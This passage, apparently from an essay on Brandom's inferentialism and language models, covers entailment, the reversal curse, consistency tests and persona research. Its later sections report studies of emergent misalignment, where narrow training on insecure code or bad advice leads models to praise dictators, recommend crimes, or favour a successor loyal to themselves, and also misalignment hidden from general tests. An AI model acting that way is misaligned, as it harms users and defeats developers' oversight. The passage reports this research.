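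Ada's withdrawal affects Cora, even though Cora has said nothing since her one remark. Cora is still committed to the claim that the mushroom is edible, because only she can take it back, but she has lost her right to make it, which came from Ada. She should drop the claim or find another reason for it. Ada is not committed to the claim that the mushroom is poisonous, since plenty of mushrooms with true gills are good to eat.

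Different people can also keep different scores. Suppose the mushroom is actually a jack-o'-lantern, which is poisonous, and Ben knows this. He can report that Ada claimed of a jack-o'-lantern that it was edible. Ada would not put it that way, because she relies on her own beliefs, while Ben works out the consequences of her words from what he takes to be the facts. Brandom uses such reports to explain how words can be about things. Ada and Ben disagree about what the mushroom is, but each can tell which mushroom the other means and draw conclusions from what the other says about it.

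He explains knowledge in a similar way. When Ben says that Ada knows the mushroom has gills, he attributes a commitment to her, treats her as entitled to it, and commits himself to the same claim.

### What Hegel adds

Brandom takes from Hegel an explanation of why these norms have authority over the people who follow them. He develops it at length in *A Spirit of Trust* (2019), his study of Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit*.

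Immanuel Kant argued that a norm has authority over a rational being only if that being accepts it. But if a man who makes a promise also decides what it requires, the promise does not constrain him, because he can count anything he does as keeping it. On Brandom's reading, Hegel solves this problem by dividing the authority. The man decides whether to promise, and other people have a say in what he has promised.

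Brandom illustrates this with chess. A player can choose whose respect she wants, and might care about the opinion of everyone at her club or only that of grandmasters. But once she has chosen, she does not control whether those people regard her as a good player.

Hegel calls this relation recognition, and it works only if it is mutual. A tyrant who demands respect from people he regards as tools gains nothing by receiving it, because on his own view they have no authority to give it. People can make commitments because each treats the others as able to hold her to them. These commitments can go further than anyone intended. A town council that declares its library open to everyone has committed itself to building a ramp, even if no councillor thought of wheelchairs.

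Concepts change when people discover that their commitments conflict. Suppose some chemists call any sour liquid an acid and expect acids to turn litmus paper red. Then they find a sour liquid that turns the paper blue. They are now committed to incompatible claims about the liquid and are not entitled to both. If they decide that some sour liquids are not acids, or that some acids don't redden litmus, they change what "acid" means. They might instead decide that they misjudged the taste.

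People can repair an inference more easily once someone has stated it. One example from deontologistics is "If water is heated it will boil", which people can correct by specifying a temperature of 100°C and a pressure of one atmosphere. Physicists gave up the inference "If something is a particle then it is not a wave" altogether.

Brandom's model for this kind of change is a judge in a common-law system, where much of the law consists of earlier decisions. When no precedent clearly covers a case, the judge has to choose which decisions matter and show that her ruling follows from them. Later judges then decide whether she got it right. So she has authority over earlier judges, whose decisions she interprets, and later judges have authority over her. The trust in Brandom's title is partly trust that later people will find what was right in our commitments, even as they correct them.

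A person's aims can change in the same way, because Brandom treats them as commitments too. Suppose a doctor aims to keep her patients alive as long as possible, but also believes that patients may refuse treatment. When a dying man asks her to stop treating him, these commitments conflict, and she may conclude that she should have been aiming at something else, such as his living in a way he finds bearable. If she is a utility maximizer, either she wanted this all along or her utility function has changed, and her earlier self would have had reason to prevent the change. Brandom's account instead allows that she has learned something about what to aim at, and that her earlier commitments gave her the reason to change.

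Brandom connects this freedom with sacrifice. A samurai who would die before breaking his code identifies with the code more than with his own survival. Brandom says that people have histories rather than natures, because they can change what they are by changing what they are committed to. A paperclip maximizer would also destroy itself if that produced enough paperclips, but the samurai could come to see, through argument, that his lord's cause was not worth dying for.

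Brandom's account doesn't guarantee that people will revise their aims for the better, so an intelligent agent may not be good. For centuries, European gentlemen held one another to a code of duelling and gave reasons under it for killing each other. A community can also protect its norms by refusing to recognize the people who would object to them.

### Does scorekeeping explain norms or assume them?

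Brandom wants norms to come from the way people treat one another, but treating someone as wrong seems to require a norm already. He takes the problem from Ludwig Wittgenstein. If following a rule always meant consulting a statement of it, we would need another rule for applying that statement, and so on without end. So some norms must be implicit in what people do.

But they cannot simply be patterns in what people do, because any finite stretch of behaviour fits infinitely many patterns. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are either examined before a certain date and green, or not examined before then and blue. Until that date, people who mean green by "green" behave exactly like people who mean grue by it. Appealing to what they are disposed to do later doesn't help, because if whatever people are disposed to do counts as correct, nobody can make a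 mistake.

Brandom's solution begins with creatures that cannot yet talk or think in concepts but can treat one another's actions as correct or incorrect. In his simplest example, they do this by hitting offenders with sticks. Hattiangadi (2003), in *Making it Implicit*, argues that this only moves the problem. She imagines that John points at something and says, "That's red," and Emma later punishes him. Emma might have taken him to be committed to saying "that's not blue" or to saying "that's not grue". If she is only disposed to hit him in some circumstances, nothing determines which commitment it was. If she has a definite rule in mind, she can already think in concepts, which is what Brandom's account was supposed to explain.

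A defender might say that we supply the norms when we interpret Emma's behaviour. Hattiangadi answers that this reverses Brandom's order of explanation, in which unspoken norms come before explicit talk about them.

Salis (2019), in *Implicit Norms*, replies that she has misunderstood what a sanction is. Following the philosopher Joseph Heath, he distinguishes a physical punishment from a change in someone's status. For example, a community might punish a man by forbidding him to attend its weekly festival. This punishment consists in losing an entitlement, so nobody has to touch him. Even a blow with a stick can count as a move in a practice if both people understand it as a response to what they expect of each other. Emma and John would know why she had hit him, but an outsider shouldn't expect to learn the reason just by watching their movements.

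This assumes that norms already exist for Emma and John to understand, as Salis accepts. He thinks Brandom never intended to build norms out of materials that contain none, and that demanding this is a prejudice.

Salis's reply protects Brandom's description of how norms work, but only by giving up an explanation of how they began. Hattiangadi quotes a passage in which Brandom says that creatures before language could treat actions as correct or incorrect by beating each other. That passage reads very much like the beginning of such an explanation.

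If only participants can tell which norm a correction enforces, measuring a language model's behaviour from outside cannot settle whether it follows norms or merely acts as if it did. People would have to treat it as a participant and see whether its answers made sense as responses to their expectations. Hattiangadi suggests that dispositions may be able to fix meaning after all, and that Brandom's theory could then rest on them. If so, the question would be easier to test, and a model with the right dispositions might mean something by its words for the same reason that people do.

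### What to expect of a system trained on discourse

Brandom distinguishes asking how people or machines manage to think from asking what would count as thinking. The first question is for psychologists and AI researchers, and he sees his own work as answering the second. To derive a prediction about trained systems from his answer, we need an assumption about what training can pick up. The obvious one is that written discourse preserves much of its writers' reasoning, since they state what follows from what, object to one another and sometimes retract claims.

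If so, a system that learns to predict discourse well should also learn material inferences, and in clusters. It would be surprising if a system used "red" fluently in every other way but could not infer that red things are coloured. Some inferentialists already interpret language models this way, though Wolfendale thinks that models trained on text absorb what a word suggests together with what it implies, and do not distinguish the two.

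A system trained only on text should be weaker at entry and exit moves, like the blind biologist. If developers then gave it a camera and tools, it should be able to connect images and actions to the inferences it had already learned. If it had to learn those inferences again from pictures, that would suggest it had learned less from text than it seemed to.

Novels and court transcripts are full of people keeping track of what others have said, so such a system should also become a good scorekeeper for the characters in a text. It may be much worse at tracking its own commitments, because its training text comes from millions of people who contradict one another, and predicting them all does not require a single consistent set of commitments. If Brandom is right, we should expect the system to be unreliable in this respect until something holds it to its claims. Whether anything can do so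 is part of the dispute over models as speakers.

The account allows that a machine could reason. Brandom discusses the prospects for sapience in computers that are neither alive nor sentient, and Negarestani builds on similar ideas. The account also sets no limit on the skills a machine could acquire without giving or asking for reasons. Chess programs, for example, beat every human player without making any claims.

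Brandom's theory also doesn't predict what aims a trained system will have. Someone who takes full part in giving and asking for reasons can revise her ends, but a system trained on records of that practice doesn't necessarily take part in it or start with good ends. The agent that finds an administrator's password while repairing a database has learned from text that contains good reasons to leave the password alone and many stories about people who used one anyway. Brandom's theory explains what it would mean for the agent to answer to those reasons, but only experiments can show whether training makes it do so.

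## What a model learns from predicting human text

Brandom's theory gives a reason to expect that a system trained on discourse will learn inferences, but pretraining never mentions inference. Developers give the network a passage of tokens, w₁ to wₙ, and adjust its weights to reduce its loss:

L = −[log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)]

P(w₂ | w₁) is the probability the network assigns to the second token given the first. A network that assigned a probability of 1 to every correct token would have a loss of zero.

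Suppose a passage reads, "The meeting was on Tuesday, but Ana thought it was a day later, so she turned up on Wednesday." A network that has learned only that the passage ends with a day of the week might give each of the seven days the same probability. "Wednesday" would then add log 7, or about 1.95, to its loss. If the network gave "Wednesday" a probability of 0.9, the word would add only 0.11. The exact passage has probably never appeared before, so the network can't rely on having memorized it, and it predicts better if it has learned that Wednesday is the day after Tuesday. *Language and Thought* (2025) even describes next-token prediction as a very basic model of every kind of inference within language.

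However, this pressure is indirect. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network may be trained on text in which "alcohol" follows "When driving, it is not safe to drink". The loss does not explicitly require "alcohol" to be unlikely after "When driving, it is safe to drink". The network has to learn that contrast from other passages.

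### Entailment in the statistics of text

The order of people's sentences also carries evidence about which sentences imply others. In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) consider someone who says, "I have two cats." She is unlikely to continue with "I don't have a cat", which contradicts her, or with "I have a cat", which adds nothing. She might well say, "One is orange." To predict such speakers perfectly, a network would need to detect contradictions and redundancy between sentences.

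Merrill had earlier turned this idea into a test of whether sentence x entails sentence y. The test compares how likely y is after x with how likely y is after y itself. Immediate repetition is completely redundant, so if y is just as unlikely after x, then x probably entails it. When the team tried the test on real models, it detected entailment well above chance on general collections of sentence pairs, but only when they reversed it, because entailed sentences were more likely than others, not less.

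This is probably because people repeat themselves, for instance when they explain something. In samples from six sources, between 0.24 and 1.88 per cent of sentences followed from the five before them, far more than if speakers avoided redundancy. A model's predictions therefore contain information about entailment, but it is mixed with information about when people bother to state what they have already implied. Extracting entailments from a model's probabilities also doesn't show that the model would draw those inferences itself.

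### The inferentialist reading

Yuzuki Arai and Sho Tsugawa, in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that Brandom's theory suits language models better than the view that a sentence's meaning is the conditions under which it is true. A text-only model never encounters those conditions. They say that if meaning depended on them, everything the model wrote would be meaningless, and they find this counterintuitive. That is a weak reason to reject the view, because some critics of language models accept that conclusion.

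They have a better argument from the way models infer. Programmers wrote logical rules into older AI systems, but nobody does this for a language model. It gets from "it is an apple" to "it is a fruit" without anyone supplying the premise that all apples are fruit. Whatever logic it has comes from patterns of use, which fits Brandom's view that material inference comes before formal logic. They also find a parallel to his account of reference, which explains a word like "it" by its links to earlier words. When BERT, an early language model, processes "That pig is grunting, so it must be happy", it links "it" strongly to "that" and "pig".

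The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that inferentialism could make "brown cows are dangerous" part of what the words mean, although neither "brown" nor "cow" has anything to do with danger. Arai and Tsugawa reply that a language model learns this sentence the same way it learns "all bachelors are unmarried", as a pattern in text. They add, following W. V. Quine, that nobody can cleanly separate truths about meaning from truths about the world.

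They concede several mismatches with Brandom's theory. The theory deals with whole propositions, while a model processes lists of continuous values. Brandom identifies names by the inferences that stay good when one name replaces another, and models do not learn names that way. They think a model's output is best understood without reference to the world, whereas Brandom holds that the world itself has a conceptual structure. They leave open whether models use concepts in Brandom's full sense.

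To show how loosely a model is tied to the world, they imagine replacing every "Apples are red" in the training text with "Apples are rainbow-coloured". The model would probably come to treat apples as rainbow-coloured, but so would a child who had never seen an apple and whose family had lied to her about their colour. The example supports the origin claim because it shows how much a model depends on its sources, but it does not show that the model's words fail to be about apples.

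### Implication and association

Wolfendale is also an inferentialist, but he considers it a shortcoming that models learn all such patterns in the same way. He separates what a word implies from what it connotes in his deontologistics review of Leif Weatherby's book *Language Machines*. In its older sense, "that's queer" implies much the same as "that's strange". But "queer" brings other topics to mind and can signal a social affiliation, which affects how a conversation continues. A network that predicts text has to learn both kinds of relation.

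Wolfendale argues that language models do not distinguish implication from association, and that this is why they have generally been better at keeping up a style than at staying consistent. He describes what they have learned as language in a "pre or proto-cognitive" form. It is useful material for reasoning, because an association can suggest an inference worth trying. But reasoning also requires giving implication priority over association, and he thinks prediction alone does not teach this.

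If he is right, models should contradict themselves in ways a fluent speaker would not, and strong associations should distort their judgments about what follows.

### Facts that models could not turn round

An early result seemed to show a basic inconsistency. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, gave GPT-3 extra training on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", each worded in 30 ways. When the description came before the name in training, the model could supply the name from the description 96.7 per cent of the time. When the questions reversed the training order, it was almost never right. If the name had come first in training, the correct name was no more probable than a random one when the model was given the description. GPT-4 had a similar problem with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent in 79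 per cent of cases, but could name the celebrity from the parent in only 33 per cent.

Anyone who claims that Daphne Barrington is the director is also committed to the claim that the director is Daphne Barrington. This inference is part of the inferential role of "is". Models make it easily when the original sentence is in the text they are reading, so they have learned it, but they do not apply it to facts stored in their weights. Similarly, most people understand "before" and "after" but cannot recite the alphabet backwards without effort.

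The problem has persisted beyond those models. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* that ordinary next-token training still gave close to zero accuracy on four sets of reversals, even though the training data contained many other facts in both orders. Training the networks to fill in hidden names raised accuracy on reversed facts about invented celebrities to 45 per cent for a Gemma model and 86 per cent for BERT. But the networks' internal representations of a fact and its reverse stayed far apart, as if each network had stored two unrelated facts.

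*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports that a different remedy, adding sentences like "the wife of Alice's husband is Alice" to the training data, raised a small Llama model's score on reversals from zero to nearly 50 per cent. Such sentences contain no new facts, and people seldom write them because readers can work them out. Human text may therefore give a model little practice in the inferences that people find too obvious to state.

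A model should not reverse every statement. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that "B is A" does not always follow from "A is B". For example, the fact that a tiger is an animal does not make every animal a tiger.

### The same question in other words

More recent tests check whether a model's answers stay the same when the questions are reworded. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 questions and reworded each in four ways. In one question, the model reads that rain always makes the ground wet and that rain is falling, and must answer whether the ground is wet. One rewording changes the rule to "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining."

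GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9 per cent of the original questions correctly but got all five versions right in only 60.3 per cent of cases. If its mistakes had been independent and no more common in the reworded versions, that figure would have been about 95 per cent. Changing a sentence to the passive voice made almost no difference. Swapping and negating the two halves of an "if" sentence, as in the rain example, reduced its score to 72.4 per cent. The larger GPT-5.4 got all five versions right in 86.6 per cent of cases, and o4-mini, which OpenAI trained specifically for reasoning, did so in 96.9 per cent. A language model can therefore be highly consistent on these questions, though all these systems had a great deal of training beyond prediction.

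These questions mostly test logical words like "if" and "not". A model might understand "cat" well and still fail on "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?", which many people would have to read twice.

Richardson and colleagues tested relations between more ordinary claims, and they used pretrained models, so their results are more informative about prediction. If a model accepts "A golden retriever is a dog", it should also accept "A golden retriever is a mammal". It should accept exactly one of "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany". They used each word's probability to estimate whether the model treats that word as an acceptable continuation, then counted how often the model respected the relation better than chance.

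On pairs of a claim and its negation, the twelve models did so in only 16 to 23 per cent of examples. On implications like the one about the retriever, the smallest Gemma model did so in 79.7 per cent of examples and the largest in 45.2 per cent. The researchers warn against concluding that larger models reason worse. Word probabilities are an imperfect guide to what a model would infer. The larger model probably doesn't know less about dogs, but it gave the specific word a higher probability relative to the general one. People write "A golden retriever is a dog" far more often than "A golden retriever is a mammal", and a better predictor will reflect this. Similarly, a model fails the Paris test if it gives neither country much probability, even though this doesn't mean it places Paris in both.

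*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that models' accuracy changed dramatically when a negation appeared as a prefix such as "un-" instead of the word "not", although the content was identical. This sensitivity to wording is harder to explain away, and it counts against the content claim.

### Valid or merely plausible

Some of a model's correct inferences may come from association rather than reasoning. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) points out that training on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" might make "All X include Z" more likely through association alone. If we replace "all" with "some", the conclusion no longer follows, but X, Y and Z are as closely associated as before.

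In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) separated the two influences by building 1,280 short arguments that varied in whether the conclusion followed from the premises and whether it was true. A model had to judge only whether the conclusion followed. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-32B, a model further trained to follow instructions, was right.

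| Example | Follows? | Conclusion true? | Answering at once | After written working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labradors are canines. All labradors are dogs. So some dogs are canines. | Yes | Yes | 100% | 99% |
| All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats. | Yes | No | 61% | 93% |
| No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. So some dogs are canines. | No | Yes | 68% | 87% |
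| All dogs are labradors. Some labradors are not canines. So no dogs are canines. | No | No | 98% | 100% |

The model scored above zero on the two middle rows, so it was not judging by plausibility alone, but its scores differed across the four rows, so it was not judging by validity alone either. The researchers found one direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to judging an argument valid and another that corresponded to judging a statement true. The two directions were closely aligned, and adding the "true" direction could change the model's verdict on validity.

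This is close to what Wolfendale's account predicts. The researchers suggest that most valid arguments in ordinary text have true premises, so a model is trained on few examples that distinguish validity from truth. This explanation also fits Wolfendale's account. Models confused validity with truth much less when they wrote out their working, and Wolfendale conjectures that such working helps to separate implication from association.

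The confusion does not show that models lack concepts, however, because people share it. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) found that both people and models judge such arguments more accurately when the content supports the logic. Most people can mix up validity and plausibility in this way and still understand a concept like "dog".

### Inferences about invented things

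The best evidence that prediction alone can teach new inferences comes from an experiment with made-up words. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) invented eight things and arranged them in a family tree, so that closer relatives shared more properties. They mixed sentences about individual things and their properties into the models' ordinary pretraining text, but never described the tree itself. The added sentences accounted for about 2 to 4 per cent of the tokens.

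The training text included one sentence in which a "bisder" "chubbles bragely", but none in which a "ruper", the bisder's closest relative, does. After training, the models still gave "ruper chubbles bragely" a higher probability than a sentence giving the ruper a property that the text had mentioned only for a more distant relative. This difference disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties, which were the only clue to the tree of relationships. The researchers could also reconstruct the whole tree from one model's internal activity.

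The models extended what they had read to cases nobody had written about, as the content claim requires. But this ability faded when the supporting sentences stopped, and with the same amount of data it was weaker in larger models, perhaps because they could memorize each fact separately.

Concluding that sparrows probably share a bone with robins is a reasonable guess based on their similarity, whereas concluding that a robin is an animal doesn't depend on such a guess. These two kinds of inference are hard to separate when the test uses real words. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (2024) found that models use both similarity and category to infer whether a thing inherits a property, and that similarity explains many of their mistakes.

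### Pictures and tools

A text-only model lacks Sellars's entry and exit moves, but developers can add something like both. A model connected to a camera might write "the pipe is leaking" in response to a photograph, and a model connected to a valve might write a command that shuts off the water.

On the blog deontologistics, Wolfendale describes two neural networks. One estimates objects' weights from videos, and the other generates videos of objects on request, making them lighter or heavier. Their internal workings may have little in common with each other or with a human brain. The networks can still share a concept of weight with people if they and people all follow inferences such as "if a is heavier than b, then b is easier to move", other things being equal. Pictures give the concept something to apply to and make it possible to correct the concept against the world.

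Developers could test this by training a model on the altered text about rainbow-coloured apples, connecting it to a camera and showing it a red apple. If the model described the apple as red and stopped treating apples as rainbow-coloured, its entry moves could override some of what it had read. If it described the apple as rainbow-coloured, the camera would have added very little.

Weatherby cautions that networks that label pictures learn from labels people supplied, so they work with human judgments about the world. This concern applies less when a model uses tools. If it runs a faulty program, the error message does not depend on what anyone has written about that program.

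### Rival explanations of the same success

Weatherby thinks the models' success is explained by structuralism, the school that grew out of Ferdinand de Saussure's linguistics and holds that a sign gets its meaning from its place in a system of signs. He told the interviewer Robin Manley that the system produces reference rather than being built up from it. A language model compresses a huge body of text into one mathematical object and generates fluent language from it, which he takes as evidence for this view. He thinks the models have captured language but not intelligence, and he doubts that "intelligence" is a coherent idea.

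Saussure differs from Brandom mainly in starting with single signs. Brandom starts with whole sentences, because only sentences can be true or follow from one another. Saussure's structuralism easily accounts for connotation, because "queer" and "strange" occupy different places in the system. But it treats contradiction as just one relation among many, which fits what pretraining produces rather well. Brandom's inferentialism better explains why it is a mistake, and not just an unusual style, to call an argument invalid because its conclusion is false.

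In *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author*, published in Programmable Mutter, the political scientist Henry Farrell compares Weatherby's account with one he shares with the psychologist Alison Gopnik and others. They regard large models as "cultural or social technologies", which represent the structures of written culture, such as its genres, and let people use those structures in new ways. A library is a helpful comparison because it holds many good arguments but draws no conclusions from them. This view supports the origin claim and gives no reason to think of a model as a participant. It is compatible with the content claim, because a cultural technology could record the inferential roles of words.

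Distributional semantics is the rival theory that assumes the least. Its central hypothesis, as Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, is that a word's distribution across a body of text can represent its meaning. Early versions counted how often "dog" occurred near words such as "bark" and stored the counts as a list of numbers. Words with similar lists should then have similar meanings. Later systems learned the numbers by predicting missing words, and today's models also adjust them to the surrounding text, so "bank" gets different numbers beside "river" than beside "loan". Since all this information still comes from distribution, Grindrod considers the models' success a partial vindication of the approach.

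Similarity alone could not explain inference. "Hot" and "cold" occur in similar contexts but exclude each other. Similarity is also symmetric, whereas "tiger" implies "animal" and not the reverse. But Merrill and colleagues found that distribution also carries information about entailment, in the way sentences follow one another. If people's inferences leave traces in the distribution of their words, a network that learns the distribution in enough detail will learn something about those inferences. Distributional semantics would then describe the evidence a model learns from, and inferentialism would describe part of what it learns.

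No experiment so far clearly favours inferentialism over these rivals. The labrador arguments come closest, because they set implication against association. They count equally against the idea that models respond only to association and the idea that models have learned inferential roles in a pure form. A supporter of distributional semantics can accept both conclusions, as can someone who, like Ned Block, explains meaning by the inferences within a single thinker. Brandom's version of inferentialism adds that a community's norms settle which inferences are correct, and testing which inferences a model draws cannot confirm this claim.

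The accounts differ in what they imply about a model's goals. On Farrell's reading of Weatherby, a language, or a mathematical model of one, can have biases but not goals. This would rule out the paperclip maximizer, an AI that decides to turn us into paperclips, without any appeal to reasons or norms. But the argument is hasty, because much of what people write is by or about someone who wants something. To continue the story in which David writes Linda a lukewarm reference, a network has to keep track of what David wants. Developers can then train it further to speak and act as one particular character.

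## Where a model's character and values come from

A base model that can continue the story of Linda and David can write the next line for either of them. Character training, which makes the model play a single character, therefore tests the motivation claim. This test could show that a model's values come from human writing without showing whether the model revises them in response to reasons.

### One model, many characters

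Someone who reads only the words "Dear Sir, I regret to inform you" might guess that a bank, a headmaster or a landlord wrote them, and each guess suggests a different next line. We can describe a base model's predictions in the same way. If x is the text so far, y is a possible continuation, and c₁ to cₙ are the characters who might be writing, then

P(y | x) = P(c₁ | x) P(y | x, c₁) + … + P(cₙ | x) P(y | x, cₙ)

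P(c₁ | x) is the weight on the first character, and P(y | x, c₁) is the chance that this character would write y. The formula describes the model's predictions and does not imply that the network stores a list of characters. If training works like learning from evidence, an example in which y follows x changes the weight of each character c:

new weight of c = P(c | x) P(y | x, c) / P(y | x)

Suppose the assistant might be careful, careless or malicious, with weights of 90, 8 and 2 per cent. In the training data, a user asks for an ordinary program and the answer contains a hidden security hole. If the careful character would write such an answer 1 per cent of the time, the careless one 20 per cent and the malicious one 50 per cent, the malicious character's weight rises from 2 to 29 per cent. A second such example raises it to 60 per cent. But if the user had asked for a flawed program to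 show a computer security class, all three characters would have supplied one about equally often, and the weights would hardly change.

### From simulators to a selected character

This way of thinking about language models is slightly older than ChatGPT. According to Astral Codex Ten, writers on AI risk in the 2010s debated agents, which pursue a goal unaided, genies, which carry out orders, and oracles, which answer questions. In the September 2022 essay "Simulators", the pseudonymous author Janus argued that language models are none of these. Janus compared a model to the laws of physics, which determine how a planet moves but have no goal for it. The characters in the text can have goals, and Janus derived a version of the orthogonality thesis from the idea that a good enough predictor could simulate characters with any goals.

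In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) think that a model's character is unsettled, with no true voice behind the characters it plays. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person playing the game picks an object and sticks to it, while a language model answers each question in a way that fits its earlier answers, without having picked anything. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that fits just as well. They add that the difference between playing an agent and being one starts to look unimportant once the model can send emails.

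That work was mainly about base models, but Marks and colleagues extend the idea to finished assistants in their persona selection model. They propose that later training refines one character, the Assistant, and that each training example makes the Assistant more like a character who would give that reply. Training on plain statements about a character can have a similar effect. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

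Marks and colleagues doubt that later training only changes how likely a model is to play each character it has already learned. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a dice puzzle and a program for poisoning a city's water. When heads meant the puzzle, the model continued the user's message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Over many versions of the test, its base model chose the two outcomes about equally often. A model that was only simulating the user should have treated the coin as fair. Either the Assistant's preferences had carried over to other characters, or the network had acquired preferences of its own.

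### Narrow lessons with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers containing security holes that the user had not asked for. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that GPT-4o originally gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 per cent of the time on a set of 48 fixed in advance. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports a rate of about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1. When Betley's team presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared, as the mixture account predicts.

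Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It differs from a jailbreak, a prompt that bypasses a model's safety training, because the model may still refuse directly harmful requests (*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, 2026).

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the effect by training models on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for ways to make money quickly. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into features people can often interpret. One feature became more active in every misaligned model they examined. In ordinary text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters.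 Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

They also found the effect in reinforcement learning, where the model received only a score for each answer. A score contains much less information than a written example of bad advice, so they suspect that training drew on something the network already represented. A "bad boy" persona appeared in the written reasoning of some of these models.

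Nadaf tested whether the relevant structure exists before the harmful training. He gave an open model the same answers twice, once attributed to a reckless speaker and once to a cautious one, and recorded the differences in its internal activity. Blocking those patterns during harmful training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking random patterns made no difference. Adding them to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4 per cent of answers. However, blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, which may be the only reason misalignment fell.

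His most useful result for the mixture account is that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects caused more general misalignment than he could explain by combining the subjects' separate effects or by the greater variety of the data. The account would predict this, since someone who gives bad advice only about medicine may just be ignorant of medicine, while bad advice in four fields suggests a bad adviser. Another of his results fits the account less well. In his own training runs, code labelled as educational produced misaligned answers (4.5 to 8 per cent) at least as often as unlabelled insecure code (1.8 to 5.2 per cent). The contrast that Betley's team found may therefore depend on the model.

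### Has the model become a villain?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case against that description in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Before any harmful training, they used the network's internal activity to measure how similar each of 822 test prompts was to the training data. After training, the more similar prompts tended to get more evil answers, with an average rank correlation of 0.73 across twelve combinations of model and data. Rewriting the same material in another format, such as turning medical advice into computer code, cut the misalignment rate by about half. They conclude that the model generalizes from its examples rather than becoming a villain in every conversation.

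A supporter of the mixture can reply that the weight on each character depends on the text so far, so a villain might appear mostly in conversations like those that introduced him. But this reply does not predict which conversations those will be, whereas similarity to the training data does. Li and colleagues also compared their models with four that they had only instructed to be evil, and in those they found almost no correlation with similarity on average. These four models differed greatly, though, and in one the correlation was as strong as it was after harmful training, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the average suggests.

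The same question affects claims to have cured a model. Wang and colleagues removed almost all of the misalignment caused by training on insecure code with about 120 examples of secure code. In later work described in *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Dubiński and colleagues found that further training on harmless data can hide misalignment from general tests, although it remained when prompts resembled the original training data. A developer who tested only ordinary conversations could believe that the model's character had recovered when it had changed in only some settings.

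### Stories about AI as training data

If the Assistant draws on characters in human writing, descriptions of AI should affect it more than most text does. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining four models of 6.9 billion weights each on about 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same sort of text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, about 1 per cent of the training data was synthetic documents about AI systems facing difficult choices, and the rest was ordinary text. The AI systems behaved well in one model's synthetic documents and badly in the other's.

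The researchers told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations, each with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to either the developers' goals or the model's own. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

| Pretraining text | Situations covered by the synthetic documents | Situations they did not cover |
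|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples made much more difference than bad ones, perhaps because ordinary text already contains so many bad ones. They also helped in situations the documents had not covered. After all four models went through the same later training and were told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the good examples chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text.

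The result for bad examples did not last. After later training, the model that had read them did better than the one that had read ordinary text. The researchers suggest that a model may be easier to train out of bad conduct if it has clearly learned what bad conduct is. In the test, models chose between two written options, which shows what they predict an AI assistant would do. An assistant with real access to a company's computers might behave differently.

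Training a model on text about villains does not always make it act like one. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that later training on relevant human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on questions and answers generated from the same content did. An answer in the Assistant's own voice gives the model much more information about the Assistant's character than a novel about a poisoner does.

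### Why values move together

Social roles naturally explain why one bad habit brings others with it. A nurse who falsifies a patient's chart breaks commitments to the patient, her colleagues and the law. People who learn of it will trust her less with the drugs cupboard, and novelists write such characters as untrustworthy in other ways too. A network that learns from their writing should learn values in the same groups. *Knowingly Wrong* finds that training models to contradict their own beliefs can induce misalignment. That makes sense if knowingly giving a false answer is better evidence of someone's character than giving one by mistake.

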